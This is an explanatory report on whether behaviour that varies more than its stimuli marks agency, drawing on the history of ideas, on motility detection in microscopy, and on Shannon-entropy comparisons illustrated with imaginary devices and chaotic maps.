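# Self-generated activity as a test of agency: is behaviour more variable than its stimuli?

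## What the criterion says and where it comes from

Self-generated activity is behaviour that no present stimulus triggers and whose form no present stimulus determines. Some biologists and psychologists take it as a mark of agency, the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. On this view, an agent's behaviour varies more than the things that happen to it. In a knee jerk, a tap on the tendon below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick. A leaf in the wind goes where the air carries it. By contrast, a fly hung from a hook inside an evenly lit white cylinder keeps trying to turn left and right, even though nothing it can see ever changes.

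Most people would say that only the fly is doing something. It is harder to say why in terms that someone could check, and doing so requires defining a few words. A stimulus is an event or condition outside the system that reaches it through its senses or inputs during the test. A flash of light during the test is a stimulus, but hunger and a flash the animal saw yesterday are not, though both may affect what it does now. A reflex is a response whose occurrence and form are determined by the stimulus. The knee jerk is the textbook example, though an imperfect one. Neurobiologist Björn Brembs's *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) points out that the brain's motor cortex feeds variability into the spinal stretch reflex, and that Jonathan Wolpaw's group can train mice, rats, monkeys and humans to make this reflex larger or smaller. A pure reflex is probably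 an idealisation at one end of a scale, with real behaviour somewhere along it.

In this test, behaviour is variable to the degree that an observer cannot predict what comes next. Residual variability is the unpredictability that remains once the observer knows the stimulus. Some of it may be noise, meaning random fluctuation that the system neither regulates nor uses, such as the tremor of a tired hand.

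### Three claims that come apart

Calling a movement self-generated can mean that the system supplies the energy for it, that no present stimulus triggers it, or that it varies more than the stimuli do. These meanings are easy to confuse because the fly's movements fit all three, while those of a leaf tumbling across a yard seem to fit none. Other movements fit only some of them.

A system is self-propelled if it moves on energy released inside it, whatever starts or steers the movement. The psychologist William James had this in mind when he denied that sticks and stones have minds because they move "always when pushed", in an 1890 passage that opens Gary Cziko's chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*. But the leg in a knee-jerk reflex is self-propelled too, since the thigh muscle supplies nearly all the energy for the kick and the doctor's hammer almost none. A set mousetrap also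 holds all the energy it needs, but it doesn't move until a mouse triggers it.

Brembs argues that spontaneous action should not surprise a scientist, because organisms keep themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium (the state in which nothing further happens without outside intervention) and so always have energy to draw on. This explains how self-started movement is physically possible, but it does not establish that any given movement started itself, as the mousetrap shows.

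Whether a behaviour has a trigger is also separate from how variable it is. A wound clock runs without a stimulus, but its movements are easy to predict. Keith Farnsworth's paper *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) excludes clockwork from agency for much the same reason, which is that the structure of the mechanism already determines what it will do next. A cockroach, by contrast, bolts when tiny hairs on its rear appendages detect a puff of air. It runs away from the side of the puff, but Brembs reports that nobody can predict the exact angle. Its behaviour therefore varies more than its stimulus, even though the stimulus triggered it.

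A leaf on its twig can flutter quite irregularly even in a fairly steady breeze, because the flow of air around a flexible surface is unstable. If the breeze counts as its stimulus, the leaf's movement is more variable than its stimulus. We therefore cannot infer anything about agency from a comparison of variability until we know that the system moves itself.

Brembs's distinction between actions and responses joins two of the claims with an "or". He defines an action as behaviour for which one cannot find an eliciting stimulus, or behaviour whose delay or strength varies so widely that the word "response" becomes useless. This seems a fair description of how biologists talk, but using it as a test involves a choice, because the two halves call for different experiments. One can keep the surroundings constant and wait, to find out whether anything triggers the movement, or repeat a stimulus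 many times and measure how much the movement varies, to find out how loosely the stimulus governs it.

### From self-movers to "initiating activity"

The idea that living things move themselves is at least as old as Aristotle, who distinguished animals, which have a source of movement within them, from stones, which something else must move. In the eighth book of the *Physics* he also raised what is still the most persistent worry about this idea: when a resting animal gets up, some part of it was already in motion, and its surroundings may well have started that motion. An apparently spontaneous act might therefore be a response to something the observer missed.

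The same worry divided two biologists in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. Jacques Loeb explained much of the behaviour of simple animals by tropisms, which are forced turns towards or away from a source such as light. If light falls unequally on the two sides of the body, the muscles on the two sides work unequally, and the animal turns until the difference disappears. Herbert Spencer Jennings replied in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) that activity needs no present stimulus. A *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, is normally already swimming when a stimulus arrives, and the stimulus changes what it is doing. The two men disagreed mostly about whether behaviour needs a stimulus to trigger it, and neither had a measure of how unpredictable the swimming was.

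Meanwhile, psychologists were looking for outward signs that distinguish behaviour from mechanical motion. McDougall gave four in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, in a chapter he added some years after the first edition. The creature strives persistently towards an end, and obstacles make it strive harder. It varies the kind and direction of its movements for as long as the obstacle remains. The whole organism takes part, whereas a reflex may involve one limb. When the situation recurs, the creature usually does a little better, rather than repeating itself exactly as a machine would.

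Spontaneity is missing from this list, which fits McDougall's theory. He held that every organism has latent tendencies to strive for certain ends, and that perceiving some object activates a tendency. On this account, a stimulus can start a thoroughly purposeful act. His longer list, in *Outline of Psychology* (1923), begins with spontaneity of movement, followed by persistence (activity that outlasts whatever impression may have started it) and then variation. The present criterion descends more directly from this later list. The earlier one is a useful reminder that persistence and flexible means, which many people regard as more impressive signs of agency, do not require an uncaused start.

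In the same year, L. L. Thurstone, later known for his work on mental testing, attacked the stimulus-response scheme. *The Stimulus-Response Fallacy in Psychology* argues that action starts in the living self, with its drives, and that the stimulus comes in midway and determines the details of how a drive is expressed on a given occasion. This view places the origin of action inside the animal but gives little reason to expect variable behaviour, because if the stimulus determines the details, two animals with the same drive in the same surroundings should behave much alike.

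The behaviourist B. F. Skinner accepted that animals act unprompted, but he did not attribute purpose to such behaviour. He distinguished elicited behaviour, which a stimulus triggers, as food in the mouth triggers salivation, from emitted behaviour, which no such stimulus triggers. His theory of learning needed emitted behaviour because a rat cannot learn that pressing a lever brings food until it has pressed the lever, and nothing in the box makes it do so the first time. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* notes that Skinner did not speculate about the precise cause of emitted behaviour, and that his theory would work even if something inside the animal generated it at random, as if by tossing a die. The consequences of the behaviour, such as the rat's food, then determine whether it recurs, so Skinner still located control in the environment. Anyone who argues that an animal acted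 on purpose because no stimulus triggered the act therefore has to address his account.

The strongest biological version of the criterion comes from Martin Heisenberg, a German geneticist who studied vision in fruit flies. *The Importance of Being Active* (Brembs, 2008) describes how he arrived at it. Heisenberg had joined a research tradition that treated the fly as an input-output system. Its standard method was the open-loop experiment, in which the experimenter shows the fly moving patterns and records its movements, but those movements don't affect what the fly sees. In a closed-loop experiment, they do. Researchers hoped that enough open-loop measurements would let them predict the fly's output for any input, including untested ones. At Würzburg, where he took a chair in 1975, Heisenberg and his colleague Reinhard Wolf found that the fly's output varied even when its input was constant.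 They also reversed the link between turning and seeing, so that when a fly turned to follow a moving stripe, the stripe moved away faster. The flies eventually learned to steer by turning the opposite way.

Heisenberg concluded that a brain, even a fly's, first produces activity and then finds out what that activity does to its input, which reverses the usual order of stimulus and response. He called this "initiating activity". The term covers more than random twitches, because the fly also uses the activity it produces. Some later arguments about agency depend on how far that use supports calling the fly an agent.

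He went on to draw a conclusion about people in his 2009 *Nature* essay, "Is free will an illusion?" In a reply, *Free will* (2009), the Belgian philosopher Etienne Vermeersch took him to be using quantum events to support free will, and objected that tying the concept to an absence of determinism confuses it. Vermeersch imagined three schoolgirls faced with the proof of Pythagoras's theorem: one is gifted, one accepts whatever she hears, and one decides capriciously. It is hard to see why the capricious girl should be the freest of the three.

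Heisenberg's German writings give chance a large role. In one, he argues that we almost always act without sufficient reasons, that chance pervades even our weighing of reasons, and that the experience of relative freedom cannot count as an illusion because no other body of experience contradicts it. In *Freier Wille und Naturwissenschaft* ("Free will and natural science"), he claims more cautiously that science has not shown free will to be illusory and has removed obstacles to studying it.

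### Brembs's proposal, and the comparative formula

Brembs tries to keep the idea that animals initiate actions while dropping the reliance on pure chance, which he agrees nobody would call freedom. He treats spontaneous action as a biological trait that animals have in degrees, so one can ask whether a fly has more of it than a snail. Brembs argues that predictable animals lose to whatever learns to predict them, so selection favours brains that inject variability into behaviour and keep that variability under control. For example, many fish that sense a sudden pressure change on one side bend into a C and dart the opposite way. The tentacled snake startles the fish with a rear part of its own body, and the fish darts into the snake's mouth.

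The argument is good, but his statement that predictability can never be evolutionarily stable looks too strong. The fish still have the reflex, presumably because most of their predators, unlike tentacled snakes, don't exploit it. His examples support the milder view, which he also states, that animals trade efficiency against unpredictability.

Brembs then counts an animal as the agent of a behaviour as long as no sufficient causes for it come from outside the organism. He does not think this is enough for responsibility. An epileptic seizure runs on the body's own energy and may need no stimulus, but nobody blames a person for harm done by its convulsions. For responsibility he looks to a model in which one stage generates options, partly by chance, and another selects among them according to the agent's reasons and desires. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be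 Quantified* sets a stricter criterion for agency itself, requiring a non-random internal process behind the choice.

The criterion that an agent's behaviour is more variable than its stimuli seems to have no canonical statement. It is best read as a summary of several proposals, none of which quite states it. Brembs comes closest when he writes that flies' behaviour is "much more variable than it would need to be", but he is comparing it with the variability of the neurons that link stimulus to response. This comparison is more demanding, because unreliable neurons would make behaviour vary more than the stimuli, and such behaviour would meet the simple criterion but not Brembs's. Chris Frith's review *The psychology of volition* (2013) makes a related point about humans, that to an outside observer a voluntary act differs from a reflex because one cannot fully predict it from the preceding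 context. "Context" is wider than "stimulus", since it can include what the person did a moment ago. A clock can therefore meet the simple criterion but would fail Frith's, because one can predict its next movement from its last.

### The order of the tests

People disagree about how much more agency requires than self-starting, variable movement. The weakest definition requires only an internal source of motion, while the strongest requires carrying out a prior intention, which is roughly where many philosophers of action begin. The tests can be run without settling this disagreement, but their order matters because a later result is hard to interpret while an earlier question is still open.

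1. Does the system move on energy released inside it? The fluttering leaf drops out at this point.
2. Is its behaviour less predictable than its stimuli, and how much residual variability is left for someone who knows the stimuli?
3. Does the variation continue when the experimenter holds the stimulus constant, and does it have a structure that noise would lack?
4. Does the system raise or lower its variability according to circumstances or consequences? Variability of this kind is controlled variability, and a die has none.
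5. Do the varied movements reach the same end when conditions differ? Biologists call this equifinality. James's example was Romeo, who climbs the wall to get to Juliet, while iron filings stay pressed against the card that separates them from the magnet.
6. How much of what brings the action about lies inside the system, and how much outside it?

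## Telling self-propelled movement from movement caused from outside

The first and weakest check is where the energy of a movement comes from. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the usual definition, which calls behaviour active when the object itself is the source of the output energy in the reaction under study. The object may have stored that energy earlier, as a wound spring does, so long as the input does not power the output directly. Behaviour is passive when all its energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or when the object only controls energy that stays outside it. The paper classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, which raises a problem discussed below.

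The definition classifies each reaction separately, so the same bird is active when it flaps and passive when it soars. Calling a movement active also implies very little else about it. Rosenblueth and colleagues count random behaviour as active, and they deny that a clock's movement is purposeful, even though it is orderly.

### Reading the energy source from a track

An observer usually has only a film of a speck one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across and must infer from its path whether it is swimming, whereas anyone can open a mousetrap and find the spring. *Microbial Morphology and Motility as Biosignatures for Outer Planet Missions* (2016) recounts that in the seventeenth century Leeuwenhoek knew the specks under his lens were alive because each had a motion of its own. Self-propelled movement, which biologists call motility, was one of the first signs of life that microscopists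 accepted.

Currents and Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles by water molecules, can both look like self-propelled movement. Currents carry everything in the water along, so the observer has to remove their effect first. Snyder, Bedrossian and colleagues (2025), in *Extant life detection using label-free video microscopy in analog aquatic environments*, filmed samples from places such as Greenland sea ice and Californian hot springs. Where there was drift, they tracked three particles that were not swimming, averaged their velocities at each instant and subtracted the result from the velocity of each swimmer. This is slightly circular, because someone must first judge which particles are not swimming, but it seems harmless when there is plenty of inert matter in view.

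The next step is to compare the remaining motion with diffusion, the gradual wandering that Brownian motion produces. One chooses a delay *t*, measures the straight-line distance between the particle's position at each moment and its position *t* later, and averages the squares of these distances to get the mean squared displacement. For a particle diffusing in two dimensions, this equals 4*Dt*. The diffusion coefficient *D* is *kT*/(6π*ηr*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the viscosity of the liquid and *r* the particle's radius. For a cell swimming in a straight line at speed *v*, the swimming contributes *v*²*t*². The typical distance a particle diffuses therefore grows with the square root of *t*, while the distance a cell swims grows in proportion to *t*.

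A bead 1 micrometre wide, in water at 20 °C, has a *D* of about 0.43 square micrometres per second. After one second its mean squared displacement is 4 × 0.43 × 1 = 1.72 square micrometres, which gives a root-mean-square displacement of about 1.3 micrometres. A bacterium swimming at 20 micrometres per second covers about 20 micrometres in that time. The table adds a slow swimmer and two other delays. The shortest delay is one frame of a film shot at 15 frames per second.

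| Delay | Bead, by diffusion | Swimming at 20 µm/s | Swimming at 1 µm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 second | 0.34 µm | 1.3 µm | 0.07 µm |
| 1 second | 1.3 µm | 20 µm | 1 µm |
| 10 seconds | 4.1 µm | 200 µm | 10 µm |

Between two frames, jostling moves the slow-swimming cell several times further than swimming does. Swimming clearly moves it further only after ten seconds, so Snyder and colleagues recommend longer recordings for cold samples, in which cells swim slowly.

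The calculation also shows why drift must be removed first. A current of 5 micrometres per second carries the bead 5 micrometres in one second and 50 in ten. That distance grows in proportion to time, as a swimmer's does, so without the correction the bead would appear to propel itself.

Real bacteria turn at irregular intervals. Over delays much longer than the time between turns, their mean squared displacement again grows in proportion to *t*, as in diffusion, but much faster. If the bacterium in the example keeps its heading for about a second on average, it spreads in two dimensions as though its *D* were roughly 200, compared with the bead's 0.43. An observer who looked only at the shape of the curve over long delays would mistake it for a drifting particle. The size of *D* distinguishes the two, but only if the observer knows how large the particle is and whether it is a single cell.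 Snyder and colleagues warn that clumps of cells can show diffusion coefficients 1,000 to 2,000 times the predicted value. By the formula, a larger object should wander less, so presumably something besides thermal jostling is moving the clumps.

### How well the method finds living cells

In the laboratory, self-propelled movement can be distinguished from Brownian motion almost perfectly. Riekeles, Schirmack and Schulze-Makuch (2021), in *Machine Learning Algorithms Applied to Identify Microbial Species by Their Motility*, tracked 50 cells from each of four bacterial species by hand, for ten seconds each, and trained standard classification programs to distinguish these paths from Brownian ones. The programs did so with more than 99% accuracy, but identified the species with at most 82% accuracy.

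Speed alone would have been a poor test of self-propulsion. From frame to frame, the Brownian particles averaged 3.0 micrometres per second and the slowest species, *Planococcus halocryophilus*, averaged 5.2. After ten seconds, however, the particles were on average 4 micrometres from where they had started, while *P. halocryophilus* was 14.6 micrometres away and *Escherichia coli* 41.7.

We should expect less than the 99% with real particles, because Riekeles and colleagues simulated their Brownian particles on a computer, as perfect spheres in perfectly still water. *Cell morphology governs directional control in swimming bacteria* (2017) reports a harder test, in which the researchers killed some of their bacteria and filmed them. They classed a cell as motile if its average displacement differed from zero or its displacements varied more than diffusion allows, and they set each statistical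 test to give a false positive once in 1,000 cases. About 1 dead cell in 300 was classed as motile, which is still a low rate but about three times what they expected from the significance level.

The errors are more common outside the laboratory. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM, software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for a spacecraft that might look for life in the oceans of Europa or Enceladus. HELM finds moving specks in a holographic video, links their positions into tracks and computes 23 features of each track, including its speed, its turning angles and how its mean squared displacement grows. A classifier then estimates the probability that the speck is swimming. To evaluate it, the team had people label 778 tracks, of which 213 were motile.

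Snyder and colleagues report a score of 0.92 for HELM on laboratory cultures. This is probably the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which would mean HELM gives a randomly chosen swimmer a higher probability than a randomly chosen drifter 92% of the time. They describe the score as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, but a ratio below one would be worse than guessing.

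Crowding and vibration cause many of HELM's errors. When specks cross paths, HELM mixes up their tracks. In one overcrowded sample with a single motile track, it gave many other tracks a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 of being motile. A bump to the microscope makes everything in view appear to swim. The team spent a week with the instruments at Mono Lake in California, where the water held far more particles than HELM could follow. Several hours of film contained two unmistakable swimmers, visible for 12 seconds in all. People found them within about ten minutes by inspecting HELM's summary images, in which colour shows when each pixel changed most. *Quantification of Motility in Bacillus subtilis at Temperatures Up to 84°C* (2022) also reports many false alarms from the automated tracking when heat set up currents in the sample, though a person could easily see which specks were moving across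 the flow.

The opposite error is harder to correct, because a cell that can swim may not be swimming when it is observed. In water from a hot spring by the Salton Sea, Snyder and colleagues saw nothing swim at 22 °C, but about 10% of the micrometre-sized particles were swimming at 25 °C and about 40% at 30 °C. A film made at room temperature would have shown only drifting particles. Failing the check is therefore evidence that the observed movement was not self-propelled, but only weak evidence that the system cannot propel itself.

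### Self-propelled things that are not alive

*Microbial Morphology and Motility as Biosignatures for Outer Planet Missions* calls meaningful, directed motion an unambiguous sign of life, provided it differs clearly from Brownian motion and diffusion. This claim depends mostly on the word "meaningful", because many lifeless things also produce directed motion that currents and jostling don't explain.

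A toy boat with a lump of camphor at its stern will cross a bowl of still water. The camphor spreads over the water and weakens the surface tension behind the boat, so the stronger tension in front pulls it forward. At the scale of bacteria, Walter Paxton, Ayusman Sen and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University reported in 2004 that rods 2 micrometres long, half platinum and half gold, swim in a 2 to 3% solution of hydrogen peroxide. The platinum speeds up the breakdown of the peroxide, and the rods travel platinum end first at up to ten body lengths, or about 20 micrometres, per second. The bacterium in the worked example swims at the same speed, so over a second or so displacement analysis would hardly distinguish the two. Jonathan Howse and colleagues found in 2007 that plastic spheres with platinum on one side also reproduce the bacterium's longer-term pattern. They move in a definite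 direction at first, and over longer delays they wander at random, but much faster than diffusion allows.

Some droplets also appear to move towards a goal. In 2010 István Lagzi, Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues at Northwestern University filled a small maze with an alkaline solution, placed a block of acid-soaked gel at one exit and released an oily droplet containing a fatty acid. In alkali, the fatty acid turns into a soap-like substance that lowers the surface tension around the droplet. As acid seeped through the maze from the exit, less of this substance formed on the side nearer the acid. The tension there stayed higher, and the imbalance drove the droplet up the acid gradient to the exit by the shortest route. The spreading acid had already marked out this route, and the droplet's surface responded to the gradient at each point, so it would be misleading to say that the droplet solved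 the maze.

These cases also make the definition harder to apply. The rods carry a catalyst, but their fuel comes from the surrounding liquid as they move. On a strict reading of Rosenblueth and colleagues, they are passive, even though nothing pushes them along. A bacterium also takes its food from the surrounding liquid, but the difference seems to be that it can store some of the energy and use it later. A film of a moving speck can't show whether its energy was stored or came from the liquid as it moved.

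It is also not always obvious where the system ends. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) discusses *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism from the gut of termites. It has four flagella, the whip-like threads with which many cells swim, but bacteria attached to its surface propel it. If antibiotics disable the bacteria, *Mixotricha* stops. It is therefore self-propelled only if the bacteria count as part of the system being tested, and the energy check cannot determine whether they do.

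### The gliding bird, and a condition to replace energy

The test has the opposite fault when applied to a soaring bird. The bird gets nearly all the energy for its flight from moving air, so Rosenblueth and colleagues put its flight in the same class as a thrown stone's. Yet the bird can choose a destination and reach it by slightly adjusting its wings. Its flight towards that destination is the best candidate for an action in this example.

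Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, use the gliding bird to argue against any definition of action in terms of energy. They say an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. They call the second requirement interactional asymmetry. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, describes the same requirement as an ability to initiate some processes and to resist the pull of the surroundings when needed.

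Barandiaran and colleagues also reject a statistical version, which identifies the agent as the side whose changes precede and predict the other's. A dive off a cliff and a fall from it are physically almost alike except for a split second at the edge, because gravity and air dominate both descents after that. This objection has force against judging a single event, but they allow that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference.

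Their own proposal starts from the thought that physical influence runs both ways. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* that of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)  and  d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Nothing in these two equations singles out an agent. The asymmetry comes from a third:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is some part of *Q*

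At times, the agent's state changes some of the conditions under which the agent and its environment interact. A diver's leg muscles push the diver off solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. When a bird tilts its wing, it changes how the wind acts on it, and the wind's energy then carries it to a different place. The agent does not have to change these conditions all the time, but it must do so systematically and repeatedly.

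This handles the bird much better than the energy criterion does. It is also much harder to check, because someone must first decide which conditions count as *p*, and a gust of wind also changes the conditions of flight. Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the environment typically does not modulate the interaction in this way. They appeal to energy again when they classify cases. The tremors of Parkinson's disease satisfy their asymmetry condition because the body is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements, and the tremors fail to count as actions only because they lack a norm.

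Like the mousetrap, a self-propelled cell may still be responding to a stimulus. Snyder and colleagues drew marine microbes towards a needle that leaked serine, an amino acid. A cell swimming towards the needle and a cell swimming in plain water may have the same displacement curve, because the serine supplies almost none of the energy for swimming. The third equation can't show whether a movement is a response either, since the agent's state *S* may itself result from something that reached it a moment earlier. Self-propulsion also doesn't show that the agent controls the movement, since a tremor and a deliberate kick can run on the same muscle's energy. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to look at how the movement varies and at what reached the system before it moved.

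## Calculating whether behaviour varies more than its stimuli

An observer can measure both the movements and the stimuli in bits and then compare them. In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain we are about which of several possible events will happen. He wanted it to change smoothly with the probabilities, to rise with the number of events when all are equally likely, and to give the same total whether a choice happens at once or in stages. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three requirements. For a behaviour *B* whose possible forms *b* have probabilities *p*(*b*), it is

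*H*(*B*) = −Σ *p*(*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*)

This is the entropy of *B* in bits. It is zero when one form is certain. With *n* possible forms, it reaches its maximum of log₂ *n* when all are equally likely. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely moves has 2. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because guessing heads is usually right.

The stimulus, *S* from here on, has an entropy *H*(*S*) of the same kind. To get the residual variability, one works out the entropy of the behaviour separately for each stimulus and averages the results, giving common stimuli more weight. The result is the conditional entropy:

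*H*(*B*|*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*,*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*|*s*)

Here *p*(*s*,*b*) is the probability that stimulus *s* and behaviour *b* occur together, and *p*(*b*|*s*) is the probability of *b* once *s* has occurred. A third quantity, the mutual information, compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

*I*(*B*;*S*) = Σ *p*(*s*,*b*) log₂ [*p*(*s*,*b*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*b*))]

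Since *p*(*s*,*b*) equals *p*(*s*) times *p*(*b*|*s*), the fraction in the square brackets equals *p*(*b*|*s*)/*p*(*b*). The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the sum splits in two. One part is Σ *p*(*s*,*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*|*s*), which is −*H*(*B*|*S*). The other is −Σ *p*(*s*,*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*), which is *H*(*B*). Therefore

*H*(*B*) = *I*(*B*;*S*) + *H*(*B*|*S*)

In words, the unpredictability of behaviour is the part that the stimulus accounts for plus the part that it doesn't.

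Exchanging *B* and *S* in the same steps gives *H*(*S*) = *I*(*B*;*S*) + *H*(*S*|*B*). Entropy is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed *H*(*S*), and a stimulus with 1 bit of entropy can account for at most 1 bit of the behaviour's entropy. If behaviour has more entropy than the stimulus, at least the excess must be residual variability. But behaviour can also have plenty of residual variability without varying more than its stimuli, because a stimulus may account for much less than it could.

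Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for agency in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. One, which they call "choice", is a positive conditional entropy. Their formula looks the same, but their *S* is the agent's internal state, so a system fails this condition if its state fully determines its action. The other two conditions are that the action changes what happens next, beyond what the state already predicts, and that the uncertainty about outcomes given causes differs from the uncertainty about causes given outcomes.

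### Four devices and one light

Four imaginary devices, invented for this report, show how these quantities can differ. At each step a light comes on at the left or the right, with equal probability and regardless of earlier steps, so the stimulus has 1 bit of entropy per step. The reflex device turns towards the light. The noisy reflex device turns towards it 90% of the time and away from it otherwise. The dice device moves left, right, forwards or backwards at random, regardless of the light. The counter repeats the same four moves in a fixed order.

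| Device | Entropy of behaviour | Part the light accounts for | Residual variability | Entropy rate of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy reflex | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Dice | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The noisy reflex device turns left and right equally often overall, so the entropy of its turns is 1 bit. Once the observer knows where the light is, the probabilities of the two turns are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

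The one-step comparison is between the entropy of a single move and the entropy of a single stimulus. The dice device and the counter pass because their moves have 2 bits of entropy and their stimuli have 1. The noisy reflex device fails, although nearly half its variability is unrelated to the light.

The counter should not pass. Someone who looks at it at a random moment can't predict its move, but anyone who has seen one move can predict the next. The entropy rate corrects for this by measuring how unpredictable each step in a series is when all the earlier steps are known. Shannon gives two ways to approximate it. One divides the entropy of blocks of *N* successive moves by *N*, and the other measures the uncertainty of the next move given the *N* − 1 before it. Both figures fall or stay the same as *N* grows, and they approach the same limit. A block of the counter's moves, however long,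 has only four possible versions, depending on where it starts, so its entropy is 2 bits. For blocks of ten moves, the first method therefore gives 0.2 bits per move. The second gives zero once it takes one earlier move into account.

In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues call the difference between the two figures redundancy, meaning how much knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the next observation. It is zero for a series of independent events and greatest for a periodic one. One-step scores don't measure it. For example, the U-value, which psychologists use to score how evenly an animal spreads its responses, is a one-step entropy divided by its maximum, and the counter would get a perfect 1.

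The rate form of the test compares the entropy rate of behaviour with that of the stimulus, which is 1 bit per step here. Only the dice device passes. The noisy reflex device fails again because its behaviour also has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step. An observer who knew both the lights and a device's own earlier moves would have 0, 0.47, 2 and 0 bits per step of uncertainty about its next move for the four devices. Most people who talk of self-generated variability probably have this ranking in mind, and some measures of internal causation also take the system's own past into account.

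### Memory and chaos

Memory can also inflate the one-step figure. Suppose a fifth device displays the last two lights: left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. The four displays are equally likely, so its behaviour has 2 bits of entropy, while the light has 1. The device passes the one-step comparison even though the lights determine everything it does. But each display repeats one light from the previous display, so only 1 bit per step is new, and the rate comparison gives the device and the light the same value.

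Shannon proved that this holds generally. If a device has finitely many internal states, and its output and next state depend only on its present state and input, then in the long run its output cannot have a higher entropy rate than its input, because the starting state and the inputs together determine all the outputs. The starting state of a device with *m* states can contribute at most log₂ *m* bits beyond those in the inputs, which over *N* steps is at most (log₂ *m*)/*N* bits per step. With a million states, this contribution is at most about 20 bits. Behaviour could then exceed the stimulus by 1 bit per step over 20 steps, but by only 0.02 bits per step over 1,000 steps.

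The theorem is about the true rate, which an observer may be unable to measure. If the dice device took its moves from a computer's pseudo-random number generator with a 64-bit starting value, its moves could never contain more than 64 bits in total, which is 32 moves' worth. Every later move would follow from the earlier ones and the program, but a table of frequencies would not show this.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) care more about what kind of memory a system has. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they distinguish memoryless systems, systems with memory but fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their own past activity, and they think agency requires the last kind. The noisy reflex device counts as memoryless, since their formula for memoryless systems includes a noise term, and the two-light display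 has memory with a fixed rule. Changing its rules doesn't exempt a system from Shannon's limit. The current rule is part of the internal state, so a deterministic learner with finitely many states is subject to the same limit as the display. A system can therefore satisfy Kagan and colleagues' condition and fail the rate comparison, while the dice device does the opposite.

Chaotic systems seem to break the limit. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeats. An observer writes down 0 when the number is below one half and 1 otherwise. If the system starts from 0.6875, the first four numbers are 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5, and the observer writes 1, 0, 1, 1, which are the binary digits of 0.6875. *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (2008) explains that this procedure, the Bernoulli shift, only reads out its starting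 value. For almost every starting value, the digits go on for ever and look like coin tosses. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) gives ln 2 per step, or 1 bit, as the rate at which small differences between starting values grow. The system receives no stimulus, so it passes the rate comparison, with 1 bit per step for its behaviour and 0 for its stimuli.

Shannon's theorem still holds because an exact number has infinitely many digits, so the system has infinitely many states. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the entropy rate of such a system at the best possible resolution. It measures how much more an observer learns about the starting condition with each measurement, according to *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024). In *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos*, Caves and Schack describe the starting condition as an archive that would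 make the system predictable if someone could read it. Standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, has no such archive for predicting which way a photon will leave a beam splitter.

An ordinary computer stores such a number to about 53 binary digits, so the doubling procedure reaches zero after fifty-odd steps. An animal's body doesn't stop like that, presumably because the random motion of molecules keeps supplying new digits. If so, chaos in a nervous system would mostly magnify noise too small to see.

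A high entropy rate is not evidence against determinism. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) recounts that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected a positive rate to distinguish the random processes studied in science from the deterministic systems. From the 1960s on, researchers found that many of those deterministic systems also have positive rates.

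### Choices that can reverse the verdict

Before calculating anything, the observer has to decide what counts as a different move, which stimuli to record and how much of the past to include. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) examines whether agency is a fixed property of an input-output system or depends on separate commitments like these. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then belong to a perspective rather than to the system. For the entropy comparison, each side seems to be right about some of the choices, because no bin width is the correct one, but whether an unrecorded sound made the animal turn is a matter of fact.

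The measured variability of a behaviour depends on how finely the observer divides it. A heading that is equally likely to point in any direction has 2 bits of variability if the observer sorts it into 4 equal bins and 4 bits with 16. Halving the bin width always adds another bit, without limit. Suppose a pointer always turns exactly towards a lamp, which may stand in any direction. If the observer sorts the lamp's position into 4 bins and the pointer's into 16, the pointer appears to vary twice as much as its stimulus and to have 2 bits of residual variability. If the observer swaps the bins, the lamp appears to vary more. The pointer is a perfect reflex device in both cases. Equal bins would remove the problem here because both variables are directions, but if the stimulus were brightness, nobody could say how many degrees of heading equal one unit of it.

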